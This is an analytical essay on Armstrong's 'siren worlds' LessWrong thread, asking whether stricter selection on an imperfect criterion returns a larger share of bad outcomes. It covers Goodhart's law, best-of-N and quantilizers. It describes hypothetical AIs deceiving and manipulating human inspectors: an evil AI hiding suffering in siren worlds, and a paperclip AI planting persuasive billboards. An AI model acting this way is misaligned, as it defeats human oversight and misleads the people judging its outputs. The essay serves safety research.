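# Does a narrower search for good outcomes find a larger share of bad ones?

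## What the question asks

In 2014 a commenter on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who work on AI safety, asked the researcher Stuart Armstrong for a reason to believe that, as a rule, "a narrower search comes up with a higher proportion of bad worlds". The worlds were possible futures for humanity, and the search was a procedure that examines many of them and picks one by how good it appears. The same question applies to any choice made with an imperfect measure, such as hiring by test score or picking drug candidates by a quick laboratory assay. The question is whether requiring a higher score increases the proportion of bad options among those that pass.

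The comment was posted under Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). In the post's thought experiment, people ask a very capable AI to design future worlds, inspect the designs and approve one, which then comes about. Armstrong argued that an unconstrained search of this kind is dangerous because a future universe is too complicated to inspect fully. He thought the top-ranked world would probably be one optimised to impress inspectors (a "marketing world"), or even one that looks irresistible and hides something terrible (a "siren world"). He recommended searching less hard, either by choosing at random among worlds that meet some standard of acceptability or by looking through only a limited number. The commenter agreed that the best-looking world would probably not be the best world, but saw no reason to think it would be worse than one chosen at random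 from the acceptable worlds. If tight searches return things nobody wants, the commenter suggested, the problem may be the criteria rather than the tightness of the search.

### The terms, on a hiring example

Suppose a firm hires bookkeepers by a written test. The firm cares about how well a person would keep its books over the next few years. That is the *true value* of a hire, or A, and the firm cannot see it when it decides. It can see the test score, which is its *criterion*, or B. Much of the literature calls the criterion a proxy.

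The *source* is the whole population from which applicants come. The *pool* is the set of applicants the firm tests, and N is their number. If the firm takes everyone who reaches a pass mark, that mark is its *threshold*. *Selection strength* is greater when a smaller fraction of the source is selected. A pass mark that one applicant in fifty reaches selects more strongly than one that two in five reach.

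Suppose the firm counts a hire as bad if leaving the post empty would have been better. The *bad share* is the fraction of accepted applicants who are bad hires, and the *base rate* is the fraction of applicants in the source who would be bad hires, before any selection. Here are some invented figures, with 1,000 applicants representing the source.

| Group | Applicants | Bad | Bad share |
|---|---|---|---|
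| Everyone (base rate) | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Score of 60 or more | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Score of 90 or more | 20 | 3 | 15% |

In this firm, the stricter search returns a larger share of bad hires than the looser one, 15% against 10%. But hiring at random would return 30%, so a strict threshold can do worse than a moderate one and still do much better than no selection. The commenter's "higher proportion" refers to the first comparison, with a broader search that applies the same criterion less strictly.

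In symbols, let $a$ be the line below which an outcome counts as bad, and let $s(c) = P(A < a \mid B \geq c)$ be the bad share at threshold $c$. The commenter's question is whether $s(c)$ rises with $c$ as a general rule. Take a loose threshold $c_0$ and a strict one $c_1$. The outcomes that pass the loose threshold are either above $c_1$ or in the band between the two, so

$$s(c_0) = w\,s(c_1) + (1-w)\,s_{\text{band}}, \qquad w = \frac{P(B \geq c_1)}{P(B \geq c_0)}.$$

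The looser threshold's bad share is a weighted average of the bad share above $c_1$ and the bad share in the band just below it. The strict threshold therefore has the higher bad share exactly when the bad share above $c_1$ is higher than the bad share in the band. In the table, the band holds 380 applicants, of whom 37 are bad, a little under 10%.

The commenter made much the same point without the algebra. If the broad set is divided into small pieces, the pieces contain on average the same proportion of acceptable worlds as the whole, so smallness alone can't raise the share of bad ones. Anyone who thinks a narrower search does worse has to explain why the top-ranked piece is worse than the pieces below it.

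The answer may also depend on what counts as a bad outcome. Participants in the thread switched between discussing worlds that people don't want and worlds that are horrific, and the shares of these can change differently as the search narrows. For example, a very strict pass mark for bookkeepers might weed out nearly all the incompetent ones but let through a few embezzlers, who are more like siren worlds and are clever enough to do well on any test. The share of bad bookkeepers among those who pass would then fall if "bad" includes incompetence, but rise if it means only fraud.

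### Two meanings of "narrow"

A search can be narrow because its standard is strict, so that few outcomes pass, or because it looks at few outcomes. The commenter meant the first. Armstrong replied that a narrower search comes up with fewer worlds, so it is less likely to include an acceptable world but also less likely to include a siren or marketing world. When the commenter pressed him, he explained that he meant drawing some number of worlds and taking the one that ranks highest.

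In that procedure, a small pool means weak selection. The top scorer among ten applicants is roughly in the top tenth of the source, and the top scorer among a thousand is roughly in the top thousandth (on average, the top 1/(N+1) for a pool of N). Hiring the best of ten people is about the same as setting a pass mark that one person in ten can reach. So a firm that cuts its pool from a thousand to ten makes its search narrower in Armstrong's sense but looser in the commenter's.

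This explains some of the misunderstanding in the thread. Armstrong thought a small pool safer because the best of a few candidates does not reach far into the top of the ranking. By the same reasoning, a strict threshold is dangerous because it does reach far. His advice in both cases is to select less strongly on B. The commenter's doubt is coherent too, since B is supposed to be the searcher's best available estimate of A, and it is odd to expect better results from using that estimate less. They disagreed about whether strong selection on B does harm, and the word "narrow" obscured this. "Strict threshold" and "small pool" are clearer terms.

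### Bad share, bad pick and shortfall

Armstrong also told the commenter that what mattered was whether the searched worlds would include even one siren world, not what proportion of them would be sirens. The commenter could not see how this changed the odds. If a pool contains no siren world most of the time and one or more occasionally, the expected number is the same as before, and so is the chance that the first world drawn is a siren. Each was partly right, because the share of accepted outcomes that are bad can differ from the chance that the one outcome picked is bad.

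The probability of a bad hire equals the bad share among those who passed if the firm picks from them at random. With the figures above, three of the twenty applicants who scored 90 or more are bad, so a random pick is bad with probability 15%. If the firm hires the top scorer instead, the result depends only on who is at the very top. Suppose that one of the three bad applicants bought the answers and was the only person to get full marks. The firm is then certain to hire him, although the bad share among those who passed is still 15%. It is just as possible that all three scored 90 and an excellent bookkeeper came top, in which case the firm hires the bookkeeper.

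Armstrong's proposal to choose at random among acceptable worlds depends on this difference. Some siren worlds will count as acceptable, but he expected ordinary acceptable worlds to outnumber them so heavily that a random pick would almost certainly miss them. A search for the highest score lacks this protection, because it will pick a siren world, however rare, if that world scores highest.

The *shortfall* is a separate measure, equal to the true value of the best available outcome minus the true value of the chosen one. Suppose the best bookkeeper among the thousand slept badly and scored 72. With a pass mark of 90, the firm cannot hire her, so it will have some shortfall whomever it hires, though that person may still be very good. A search can therefore miss the best outcome every time and still return hardly any bad ones.

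Much of the commenter's case rests on the difference between missing the best outcome and finding a bad one. Suppose A and B are functions over possible worlds, and B approximates A. Their peaks will probably be in different places, and a high enough threshold on B will exclude A's peak. This shows that the search will miss the best outcome, but it gives no reason to think that B's peak scores very low on A, or even below A's average. The commenter offered a simple model in which A and B are uncorrelated within the acceptable set. Maximising B is then, on average, no better or worse for A than picking at random from that set. The commenter added that this model should be on the pessimistic side, since B was designed to approximate A.

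Armstrong accepted that a difference in peaks was not enough, and said this was why he had given further arguments for expecting a marketing world to be bad. Elsewhere in the thread he warned that even if some worlds do well both on something the searcher asked for and on something the searcher forgot to mention, the world with the most of what was asked for may not have much of what was forgotten. He is right, and this removes one reason for optimism about the top-ranked world, but it doesn't establish how often such a world is bad.

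### Goodhart's law

Armstrong connected his argument with Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, originally said that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse when somebody puts pressure on it to control something. Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in the 1990s, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made the usual wording famous.

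Several different mechanisms go under this name. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguished four, which look like this in the hiring example:

- Regressional: a high score is partly ability and partly luck, so a firm that selects for high scores also selects for luck.
- Extremal: at extreme scores the usual relation between score and ability no longer holds, perhaps because the people up there are hobbyists who collect test results.
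- Causal: the firm acts on the score itself, for instance by coaching applicants for the test, and scores go up while bookkeeping stays the same.
- Adversarial: applicants with aims of their own learn how the firm selects and exploit it, as the man who bought the answers did.

Manheim and Garrabrant modelled selection as a threshold on the measure, which is narrowness in the commenter's sense. Their regressional case does not support the claim, because they expect true value to be higher among the selected than it would be without selection, even though it falls predictably short of the score. Their extremal case leaves the question open, since a relation that changes at the extremes could change by a little or a lot, and for better or worse. A causal effect does not have to leave anyone worse off overall either. When a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, scores on two tests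 that used to correlate may stop doing so. Manheim and Garrabrant noted that the result can still be better than if the teacher had done nothing, although pushing further may be counterproductive.

In the causal and adversarial variants, unlike the others, somebody acts on the candidates. This changes the source, so the firm can no longer rely on what it knew about scores and ability in the old one. Along these lines, a later reader of the LessWrong post classified the AI that deliberately builds a siren world as adversarial Goodhart, and siren and marketing worlds that exist among the possibilities without a builder as regressional or extremal. The reader also asked whether the scenarios were an argument against optimising, or only against optimising without a careful model of one's own uncertainty and preferences. Armstrong largely agreed with the latter, but thought that some pressure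 against optimisation might still be useful.

"Ceases to be a good measure" is ambiguous. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) examined whether the criterion and true value stay correlated among the accepted outcomes as the threshold on the criterion rises without limit, and where the average true value goes. If the correlation stays positive and the average true value approaches its maximum, there is no Goodhart effect. In the benign case, the correlation fades to zero but the average true value still approaches its maximum. In the weak case, the average true value levels off below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum.

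Papers use the labels "weak" and "strong" differently. In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), "weak" means that the correlation fades to zero and further optimisation becomes useless, and "strong" means that the correlation turns negative and average true value falls as optimisation continues. According to the results it summarises, which of these happens depends on how common very large errors in the criterion are compared with very large true values.

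The benign case shows why Goodhart's law, even where it holds, does not answer the commenter's question. Among applicants who all scored 98 or more, the test may barely distinguish better applicants from worse ones, yet the group may be the best the firm has ever hired. In the strong case of Majka and El-Mhamdi, the claim does hold. If true value has a floor, and its average among accepted outcomes approaches that floor, then by Markov's inequality the fraction of them above any higher line approaches zero, and the bad share approaches 100%.

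Between these extremes, a result about averages does not show how the bad share changes. A firm might make ten hires, nine worth 10 each and one worth −5, for an average of 8.5. With a stricter test, it might hire eight people worth 20 each and two worth −5 each. The average rises to 15, but the bad share doubles to 20%.

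## The argument for the claim and the reply that broad search finds bad outcomes too

Armstrong's case against strong selection starts with the inspector. In *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, he used "inspection criteria" for everything a person brings to judging a proposed world. That includes values and preferences, but also habits of looking, summary measures and clever schemes for finding out what is really going on. All of it together is the criterion B. The argument then has six steps:

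1. A future universe is vast, and any inspection criteria are far simpler than the universe they judge.
2. Some worlds therefore satisfy the criteria although they contain an enormous amount of suffering.
3. A search for the highest score favours whatever raises the score. Manipulating the inspector raises it, so the worlds at the top will be extremely good at seeming good.
4. Such worlds are unlikely to be good, because the best way of seeming good may rule out being good.
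5. They are also rare, and ordinary worlds that an inspector would call acceptable are much more common.
6. So a random pick from the acceptable worlds is probably good, and the top-ranked world probably isn't.

The siren world supports the first two steps. Armstrong imagined an evil AI that hides its character. People have confined it so well that it can do harm only by choosing which worlds to present. It designs a world that looks complicated and a little wrong at first. As the inspector studies this world, he feels he is learning what goodness is, and he finds a satisfying answer to every doubt he raises. The AI hides the suffering at a level of complexity he will never reach. Armstrong then dropped the AI from the story. If the AI could design such a world, that world is possible, so a search through all possible worlds would come across it.

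This shows that siren worlds exist unless the criteria are perfect. On his account, adding more checks doesn't change that, because the checks become part of the criteria. If people filter by a summary, then run automated tests, then take a brief look themselves, the search will find worlds that get past all three.

The argument doesn't show how common siren worlds are. Armstrong allowed that good worlds might well outnumber them, since a siren world needs both suffering and a vast apparatus to conceal it. One commenter argued that a siren world might take more information to specify than a good world, because its builder must both understand human values and want to seduce people. Armstrong replied that siren worlds are rare but dangerous because of their high scores. That is a fair answer for a search that takes the single highest score, but the random pick in step 6 is safe only if siren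 worlds are rare.

### Happy people and puppets

Unlike a siren world, a marketing world can arise without malice, and anything bad in it is a side effect. Armstrong gave the example that wiring people's mouths into a smile displays happiness more reliably than making them happy does. He added that in a "eutopia", his word for a truly good world, people wouldn't keep announcing their happiness in case somebody was watching.

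A commenter allowed that there may be many very bad outcomes that look very good, but doubted that this made the best-looking world a bad one. Armstrong answered with a contest between two superintelligences. One looks after independently happy people and does not aggressively compel them. The other has human-like puppets that it can make do anything and appear to feel anything. An outside observer, who can't tell that the puppets are controlled, scores both worlds on a scale that both superintelligences know. Armstrong asked which superintelligence could get the higher score.

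The example works because control over appearances adds options. Let $F$ be the set of appearances that the free people could present and $P$ the set that the puppets could present. The puppets can imitate anything the free people do, so $F$ is contained in $P$, and

$$\max_{x \in P} B(x) \;\geq\; \max_{x \in F} B(x).$$

The inequality implies that the puppet world can always look at least as good as the world of free, happy people. It looks better only if those people would not produce the best possible appearance by themselves, which is why Armstrong needs the remark about people announcing their happiness. The inequality also doesn't account for resources. If running convincing puppets takes more resources than keeping people happy, the second superintelligence may be able to produce fewer appearances, and $F$ need not be contained in $P$.

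The commenter was not persuaded, and imagined people who know that their existence depends on looking attractive to an inspector. They might cover their world in flashing lights and live as they please in the parts too deep for the inspector to see. Such a world would score very well and be quite pleasant. Armstrong answered that an AI unwilling to sacrifice people's happiness for the score is still at a disadvantage against one that is willing.

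He is right about that, but a disadvantage can be small. If free worlds can score up to 97 and puppet worlds up to 99, a puppet world comes first. But a threshold of 95 lets in both kinds, and the share of bad worlds above it depends on how many of each there are, which the example doesn't specify. The argument is about the top-ranked outcome, and extending it to strict thresholds in general requires knowing how the numbers of each kind change as the threshold rises.

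### What the commenter's challenge comes to

The commenter who asked for support was questioning step 4 and the comparison in step 6. A looser search returns worlds that score lower, not the same worlds without the manipulation. A world can score lower because it manipulates less or because it is worse. Similarly, a firm that lowers its pass mark from 90 to 60 lets in some able bookkeepers who are bad at tests, but also people who can't reconcile an account.

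In the commenter's model, where A and B are uncorrelated among the acceptable worlds, "uncorrelated" has to mean more than a correlation coefficient of zero. Suppose acceptable worlds score 1, 2 or 3 on B, equally often, and that their true values are 0, 10 and 0 respectively. The correlation is exactly zero, but the top score always gives a true value of 0, while a random pick averages 3.3. For the average to stay put, it has to be the same at every level of B. The bad share needs a stronger condition still:

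$$P(A < a \mid B = b,\ \text{acceptable}) = P(A < a \mid \text{acceptable}) \quad \text{for every } b.$$

If high-scoring worlds had the same average true value as the others but a wider spread, more of them could fall below the line $a$. So the commenter's model works if the commenter means that score and true value are fully independent, as I think they do.

The model is a counterexample because it satisfies every assumption Armstrong had stated explicitly, yet his conclusion fails in it. His conclusion therefore needs a further premise. The commenter also claims that the model is, if anything, too pessimistic. That claim is less secure, because people design a criterion with ordinary cases in mind, and it can be a good guide across those cases but a poor one among worlds that all score extremely well. The dispute is about whether the criterion remains a good guide among those worlds.

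The commenter also tried to supply the missing premise. Perhaps a world that scores very high on B is simpler than an average world, and a simple world is unlikely to contain much of what people value. Or perhaps it is more complex, in some way that is bad for A. These were guesses, and they conflict, but either would complete the argument if someone could show that it was true.

### Does optimising one thing sacrifice the rest?

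Another participant replied with the intuition that optimising more for X sacrifices more of everything else, except what X inevitably brings with it. Where seeming better and being better conflict, a search for the best impression will select what seems better. Armstrong made a similar point using apples as A and bananas as B. The world with the most bananas probably has no apples, because growing bananas uses all the land and labour.

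This gives a mechanism by which the top of B could be bad for A. It assumes that A and B compete for something limited and that B gives no credit for apples. As a response in the thread pointed out, it also needs an assumption about the looser search. In ordinary life, people have already optimised most things for several competing purposes, so when they relax one demand they get more of the others, because somebody is still working for those. This doesn't carry over to a random world that meets a lower standard on X, because nobody there is working for the other purposes.

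A cook who has to serve every dish within four minutes will cook worse than the same cook with twenty minutes, because he will use the extra time on the food. But a restaurant picked at random from all those that serve within twenty minutes may be slow because it takes care or because its kitchen is a mess. Similarly, a world with few bananas may be full of orchards, or it may be a desert.

Another objection was that the things people value tend to come together in practice. One commenter expected that if he asked only for a low abortion rate, he would also get a world with little poverty, sexism or sexually transmitted disease. Armstrong answered that the commenter would get a world with no conception, or possibly no humans. The commenter then argued that if an engineer optimised a car for speed, efficiency and durability but forgot to mention aerodynamics, the car still wouldn't be shaped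 like a brick, because a brick can't be fast and efficient.

How much the unmeasured features of an outcome suffer depends on how many of them a high score requires. A car can't be fast on a track without a suitable shape, so a search for speed also selects for shape, even if the criterion doesn't mention it. A world can reach a given abortion rate in many ways, including some dreadful ones. Armstrong's inspection criteria are even less like the speed test, because they depend on impressions. He said that a marketing world would remove real liberty whenever that improved the appearance of liberty. Similarly, a search for the car that most impresses buyers in a brochure could well return something that photographs well but doesn't work as a car.

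One sceptic in the thread proposed that, once an AI can search for worlds, people could give it only half of their actual requirements and count how often the results meet the other half. Repeating this with looser and stricter standards for the stated half would measure almost exactly what the challenge is about. The test is limited because people can only hold back requirements they know they have.

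### Two regimes, or three

The participant who said that optimising X sacrifices the rest also said that seeming good and being good go together across worlds in general. Among worlds that all seem very good, however, the correlation may gradually turn negative as the search continues. The suggested reason was that a world becomes harder to improve as it gets closer to perfect, while exploiting a human bias stays about as hard as before, so at some point manipulation becomes the easier way to raise the score.

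The argument makes it plausible that further gains in the score will stop reflecting gains in true value. For true value to fall, the manipulation must also do damage or use up something the good parts of the world need. Otherwise the correlation between the score and true value only fades to zero. The participant conceded that the best-seeming world might still be very good, though worse than the best world. But if it were "some kind of hell", maximising the impression would find it.

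A comment elsewhere in the thread on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* described two regimes. While the threshold is low, B is a fair proxy for A, and raising the threshold raises the average true value of the worlds that pass. When the threshold is high, B stops being a good proxy, and the search ends with a world that does very well on B but not so well on A. The comment rejected the conclusion that people draw from these two regimes, though they seem to support Armstrong, because relaxing the threshold lets in worlds that are worse on A as well as worlds that are better.

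Invented figures can illustrate the gap. Of 1,000 acceptable worlds, 900 score between 60 and 79 and 100 score 80 or more. In the lower group, 180 worlds (20%) are bad. The table gives three possibilities for the upper group.

| Criterion among worlds scoring 80 or more | Bad worlds among those 100 | Bad share with threshold 60 | Bad share with threshold 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still a useful guide | 10 | 19% | 10% |
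| No guide at all | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| Misleading | 50 | 23% | 50% |

A criterion that merely stops working belongs in the middle row, where the stricter threshold makes no difference. The claim that a narrower search returns a larger share of bad worlds is true only in the bottom row. A criterion can't get there just by becoming less useful. There must also be another cause, such as a trade-off between seeming good and being good, or candidates that try to deceive.

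The comment also said that the peak of B is still the best bet, because B is the best available estimate of A. That follows if B is calibrated, meaning that worlds with a score of $b$ have an average true value of $b$. The average true value above a threshold then equals the average score above it, and both rise with the threshold. But an inspector's impression isn't automatically calibrated. An inspector who finds a world dazzling would have to lower its score to account for the chance that the impression comes from manipulation. Even then, the result applies only to the average true value, not to the share of bad worlds.

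### What a broad search returns

A broad search is still not safe. If only a fraction $g$ of the source is good, a world drawn without any selection is bad with probability $1-g$. Armstrong thought good worlds were extremely rare. He guessed that a search through a thousand random worlds would almost certainly find nothing of any quality, and that finding good ones would probably take at least a trillion. His "random acceptable world" therefore takes a very demanding search to find. Nearly all of the selection happens in reaching the standard of acceptability, and he advises only that the search stop there.

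Whether that standard is demanding enough depends on how often good and bad worlds pass it:

$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})}.$$

Suppose one world in a million is good, and a loose standard passes 90% of the good worlds and one in a thousand of the bad ones. The odds that a world that passes is good are about 900 to a million, so more than 99.9% of the worlds that pass are bad. If a stricter standard passes half of the good worlds and one in ten million of the bad ones, the odds rise to five to one, and only about 17% of the worlds that pass are bad. The narrower search is far better in this example, although it rejects half of the good worlds.

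The formula also separates whether the stricter standard does better from how bad the results are, two questions that the thread confused. The first factor on the right, the odds in the source, is the same for both standards, so whether the stricter one does better depends only on the second factor, the ratio of the pass rates. The bad share falls if bad worlds drop out faster than good ones as the standard rises, and it rises if good worlds drop out faster. The odds in the source affect how bad the results are under either standard, and when good worlds are very rare, a loose standard has little chance of returning one.

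This is why Armstrong's most practical suggestion changes where the candidate worlds come from. Suppose humanity faces 25 yes-or-no decisions that could affect its future, such as whether to turn on each of 25 different AIs, or more ordinary choices about stocks and charities. These decisions lead to $2^{25}$ possible futures, about 33.6 million. Armstrong thought so few worlds were unlikely to include a marketing world, provided that none of the AIs was itself trying to score well on inspection. He also thought they were far more likely to include an acceptable world than 33 million random ones, because they follow from decisions that people believe are important.

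The second expectation rests on the fact that these futures all grow out of the present world, with its people and institutions, which already rules out most of the ways a universe could be worthless. It doesn't depend on searching less hard. The challenger saw that a similar restriction might be at work elsewhere in the argument. Perhaps "choose randomly among the acceptable worlds" tacitly meant choosing them in proportion to how plausible they are. Worlds are more plausible if humans would act to bring them about, and humans act on their preferences, so weighting by plausibility implicitly brings in a good deal of information about A. Taking the top of B over all possible worlds brings in none of that information. The challenger at first missed the passage about realistic worlds, then apologised and noted that it made the assumption explicit, though apparently only for that one proposal.

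A firm could make the same mistake. It picks at random from people its own bookkeepers recommended who also passed an easy test, and compares them with the highest scorer in the whole country. The recommended group may do better, but that would only show that recommendations are informative. To learn whether high scores are dangerous, the firm would have to compare high and low scorers among the people its bookkeepers recommended.

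The challenger suggested two other ways the broad search might have an unnoticed advantage. People might judge acceptability by a more reliable standard than B, and then look for the maximum of B over all worlds, including those the better standard would have excluded. Or acceptability might be a compromise between B and A, so that a world can count as acceptable by doing well on either.

Two dice, A and B, show how the compromise works. A throw is acceptable if they add up to at least 7. Among the 21 acceptable combinations, A averages 4.3 and is 2 or less in three of them, or 14%. A narrower search keeps only the combinations in which B is a six. Any value of A is acceptable alongside a six, so acceptability no longer gives any information about A. A then averages 3.5 and is 2 or less a third of the time, exactly as it would with no selection. The narrower search has more than doubled the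 share of low values, although the dice have no influence on each other.

In each of these cases the challenger's diagnosis is correct: the broad search does better because it uses information that B lacks. Armstrong's advice can survive the diagnosis, though. People may be unable to write that information into B, and then strong selection on B can override it. The source gives some protection as long as selection stays moderate, because

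$$P(\text{bad} \mid B \geq c) \;\leq\; \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(B \geq c)}.$$

If one future in a million in the source is a catastrophe, a random pick from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a catastrophe, however misleading the criterion is. For a pick from the top millionth, the bound rises to 1, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is also useless when most of the source is bad, as in Armstrong's space of all possible worlds, unless "bad" means something rarer than not being good.

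### Disappointment and catastrophe

Broad and narrow searches may also fail in different ways. If most worlds in a poor source are empty, dull or mildly unpleasant, a broad search will mostly return worlds like that. Armstrong feared much worse worlds that score very well. Suppose a loose search returns a disappointing world 60% of the time and a catastrophe 0.1% of the time, while a strict search returns a disappointing world 10% of the time and a catastrophe 2% of the time. The strict search has a smaller share of bad worlds, 12% against about 60%, but twenty times the share of catastrophes. On these figures, the loose search is the better choice only if a catastrophe is more than about 26 times as bad as a disappointment. Many people would consider a universe full of concealed suffering much worse than that.

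So the challenger can be right about bad worlds in general while Armstrong is right to prefer the looser search. But that defence works only if catastrophes that look acceptable are rare in the source, and several people in the thread doubted that they are. One pointed out that people are more likely to build an AI with botched good intentions than one that gets everything right, and that the resulting worlds may look like siren or marketing worlds. If so, a source of realistic futures would contain many attractive catastrophes, and choosing at random among the acceptable worlds wouldn't avoid them.

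Another commenter applied this to the 25 decisions. Suppose one is whether to buy shares in a small AI company, and the company uses the money to build an AI that cares only about making paperclips. That AI exists only in futures where people bought the shares, so it has a reason to make those futures appealing to whoever inspects them. It might put up billboards with persuasive arguments for building it, and instructions, wherever the inspector is likely to look. Armstrong's proviso therefore has to cover every AI that might arise in any of the 33 million futures, including ones nobody thought of when making the list.

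Accepting less than the best gives no protection if an adversary supplies the candidates, as the evil AI does in the original story. A commenter objected that such an AI could present mostly evil worlds in disguise, so settling for an acceptable one would be as dangerous as looking for the best. Armstrong agreed, and thought settling would probably be more dangerous.

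## How many candidates the search looks at

An adversary who supplies the worlds can fill the pool with sirens. If the search draws worlds at random instead, a larger pool is more likely to contain one. Armstrong gave the commenter an example in which one world in $10^{100}$ is acceptable and one in $10^{120}$ is a siren or marketing world (a *deceptive* world, for short). The search draws N worlds and takes the one that ranks highest. Armstrong assumed that a deceptive world always ranks highest if the pool contains one, and that otherwise an acceptable world does if there is one. He suggested searching through $10^{101}$ or $10^{102}$ worlds.

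The chance that the pool contains no acceptable world is

$$(1-10^{-100})^N \approx e^{-N/10^{100}},$$

and the chance that it contains at least one deceptive world is

$$1-(1-10^{-120})^N \approx 1-e^{-N/10^{120}}.$$

The last column of the table is for a different rule. Under this rule, the search goes through the pool in order and stops at the first world an inspector would accept. Deceptive worlds always pass this inspection.

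| Pool size | No acceptable world in the pool | Top-ranked world is deceptive | First world to pass is deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{101}$ | $e^{-10}$, about 0.005% | $10^{-19}$ | $10^{-20}$ |
| $10^{102}$ | $e^{-100}$ | $10^{-18}$ | $10^{-20}$ |
| $10^{110}$ | practically 0 | $10^{-10}$ | $10^{-20}$ |
| $10^{120}$ | practically 0 | 63% | $10^{-20}$ |
| $10^{121}$ | practically 0 | more than 99.99% | $10^{-20}$ |

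A pool of $10^{120}$ worlds contains about $10^{20}$ acceptable worlds and, on average, one deceptive world. These proportions are the same in the source and in every other row. The deceptive world becomes a likely pick only because the search always takes the top-ranked world.

Armstrong pointed out that there is a best pool size, which depends on the proportions and on how much the searcher values each kind of world. If picking a deceptive world is $r$ times as bad as finding nothing acceptable, the best size is roughly $10^{100}\ln(10^{20}/r)$. That is $4.6 \times 10^{101}$ if the two are equally bad and $3.2 \times 10^{101}$ if deception is a million times worse, so $r$ hardly matters. The two proportions matter a lot, and nobody knows them. In Armstrong's extreme case, where every world is acceptable, the best pool size is one, because a larger pool only adds a risk of sirens.

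### Taking the first acceptable world

The commenter's objection, that the share of sirens is what counts, is correct for the rule in the last column. The first world to pass is deceptive with probability

$$\frac{10^{-120}}{10^{-100}+10^{-120}} \approx 10^{-20},$$

and looking at more worlds doesn't change this. It is also correct for a random pick from all the worlds that pass. Armstrong's answer, that what matters is whether the pool contains any siren at all, is correct for a search that takes the top-ranked world, provided that sirens do come top.

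The example made the argument much clearer to the commenter but didn't settle the original doubt, because it assumes that deceptive worlds rank highest. If deceptive and acceptable worlds had the same distribution of scores, every world that passed would be equally likely to come first. The top-ranked world would then be deceptive about once in $10^{20}$ searches, even with a pool of $10^{120}$.

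Another participant suggested stopping at the first acceptable world, and Armstrong added the idea to *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* as an improvement on his own. The searcher doesn't have to know the proportions to choose a pool size, because the search continues until a world passes, which takes about $10^{100}$ draws on average in the example. But the result is no better than a typical acceptable world.

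A searcher who wants a better outcome has to look at more candidates. One commenter compared this to pressing a button that pays money but has a one in five million chance of killing whoever presses it. If each press instead shows a future world, the person can stop at any time and take the best so far, but will be unable to resist a siren if they uncover one. The risk is the same at every press, while the expected improvement shrinks as the best world so far gets better. If the values of ordinary worlds follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one unit, the press after the Nth improves the best world by $1/(N+1)$ units on average. If a siren would mean a loss of 1,000 units, each press has an expected loss of 1/5,000 of a unit, so the person should stop after about 5,000 presses, when the total risk has reached 0.1%.

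The commenter concluded that the best search is usually unconstrained but finite. Armstrong replied that he would call that a constrained search too. The commenter also warned against pressing the button if the AI can lie about the worlds or choose which ones to show.

### A limit on best-of-N

Drawing N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score is known as *best-of-N*. Its risk has an upper limit that doesn't depend on what the criterion rewards. The search can only return something that is in the pool, so for any set $S$ of outcomes,

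$$P(\text{pick in } S) \;\leq\; 1-(1-P(S))^N \;\leq\; N\,P(S).$$

Best-of-N therefore multiplies the probability of any kind of outcome by at most N. If one outcome in a million is a catastrophe, the best of 1,000 draws is a catastrophe at most one time in a thousand. This holds even if an AI trying to cause a catastrophe does the picking, as long as it has no influence on the draws.

The actual factor depends on where the outcome ranks. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probabilities for a finite set of outcomes with no tied scores. If $F$ is the share of the source that scores no higher than a given outcome, and $F^-$ is the share that scores strictly lower, best-of-N returns that outcome with probability $F^N-(F^-)^N$. With a pool of ten, for example, an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand becomes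 almost ten times as likely if it has the highest score, and about a fiftieth as likely if it ranks in the middle.

So best-of-N reaches the limit only for rare outcomes at the very top of the ranking, which is where Armstrong put his deceptive worlds. If catastrophes are equally common at every score, the increases and decreases cancel, and best-of-N leaves their probability unchanged. The limit also stops being informative once N times the base rate reaches 1, as it does in the example at $10^{120}$.

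### Quantilizers

*Satisficing* means accepting any outcome that meets some standard, but it doesn't specify which acceptable outcome to choose. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule for choosing, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarised. Her *quantilizer* ranks the actions in a trusted source by the criterion and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to how common each action is in the source. The source might be the actions a person would be likely to take. With $q=1$ the quantilizer imitates the source, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions that occur in the source.

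Every action in the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and every action outside it gets probability zero. An action on the boundary may get a probability between these two. Carey (2019) proved in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely. The same limit applies to a random pick above a threshold, where a base rate of one in a million and $q=0.01$ gave a risk of at most one in ten thousand. The quantilizer reaches this limit when every catastrophic action is in the top 1%. If catastrophic actions are spread evenly over the ranking, the risk stays at one in a million.

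The same reasoning applies to costs that are never negative. The expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the source, and the expected cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that of the source. Suppose an AI is asked to cure cancer, and it could lower cancer rates by giving people another fatal illness. If the source contains almost no plans like that, a quantilizer will rarely choose one, however well they score.

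Taylor also proved that quantilizing is optimal among rules with the same limit on worst-case expected harm. Suppose the searcher knows that the source has low expected harm, but not which actions are harmful. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the action whose probability the rule has multiplied most. To get the highest expected score without multiplying any probability by more than ten, the searcher should start with the best-scoring actions and multiply their probabilities by ten until they add up to one, which gives a 0.1-quantilizer.

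A comparison with best-of-N shows how much this matters. If scores in the source follow a normal distribution, the average score of the pick, in standard deviations above the source's mean, is:

| Largest increase in any probability | Quantilizer | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.75 | 1.54 |
| 100 times | 2.67 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 times | 3.37 | 3.24 |

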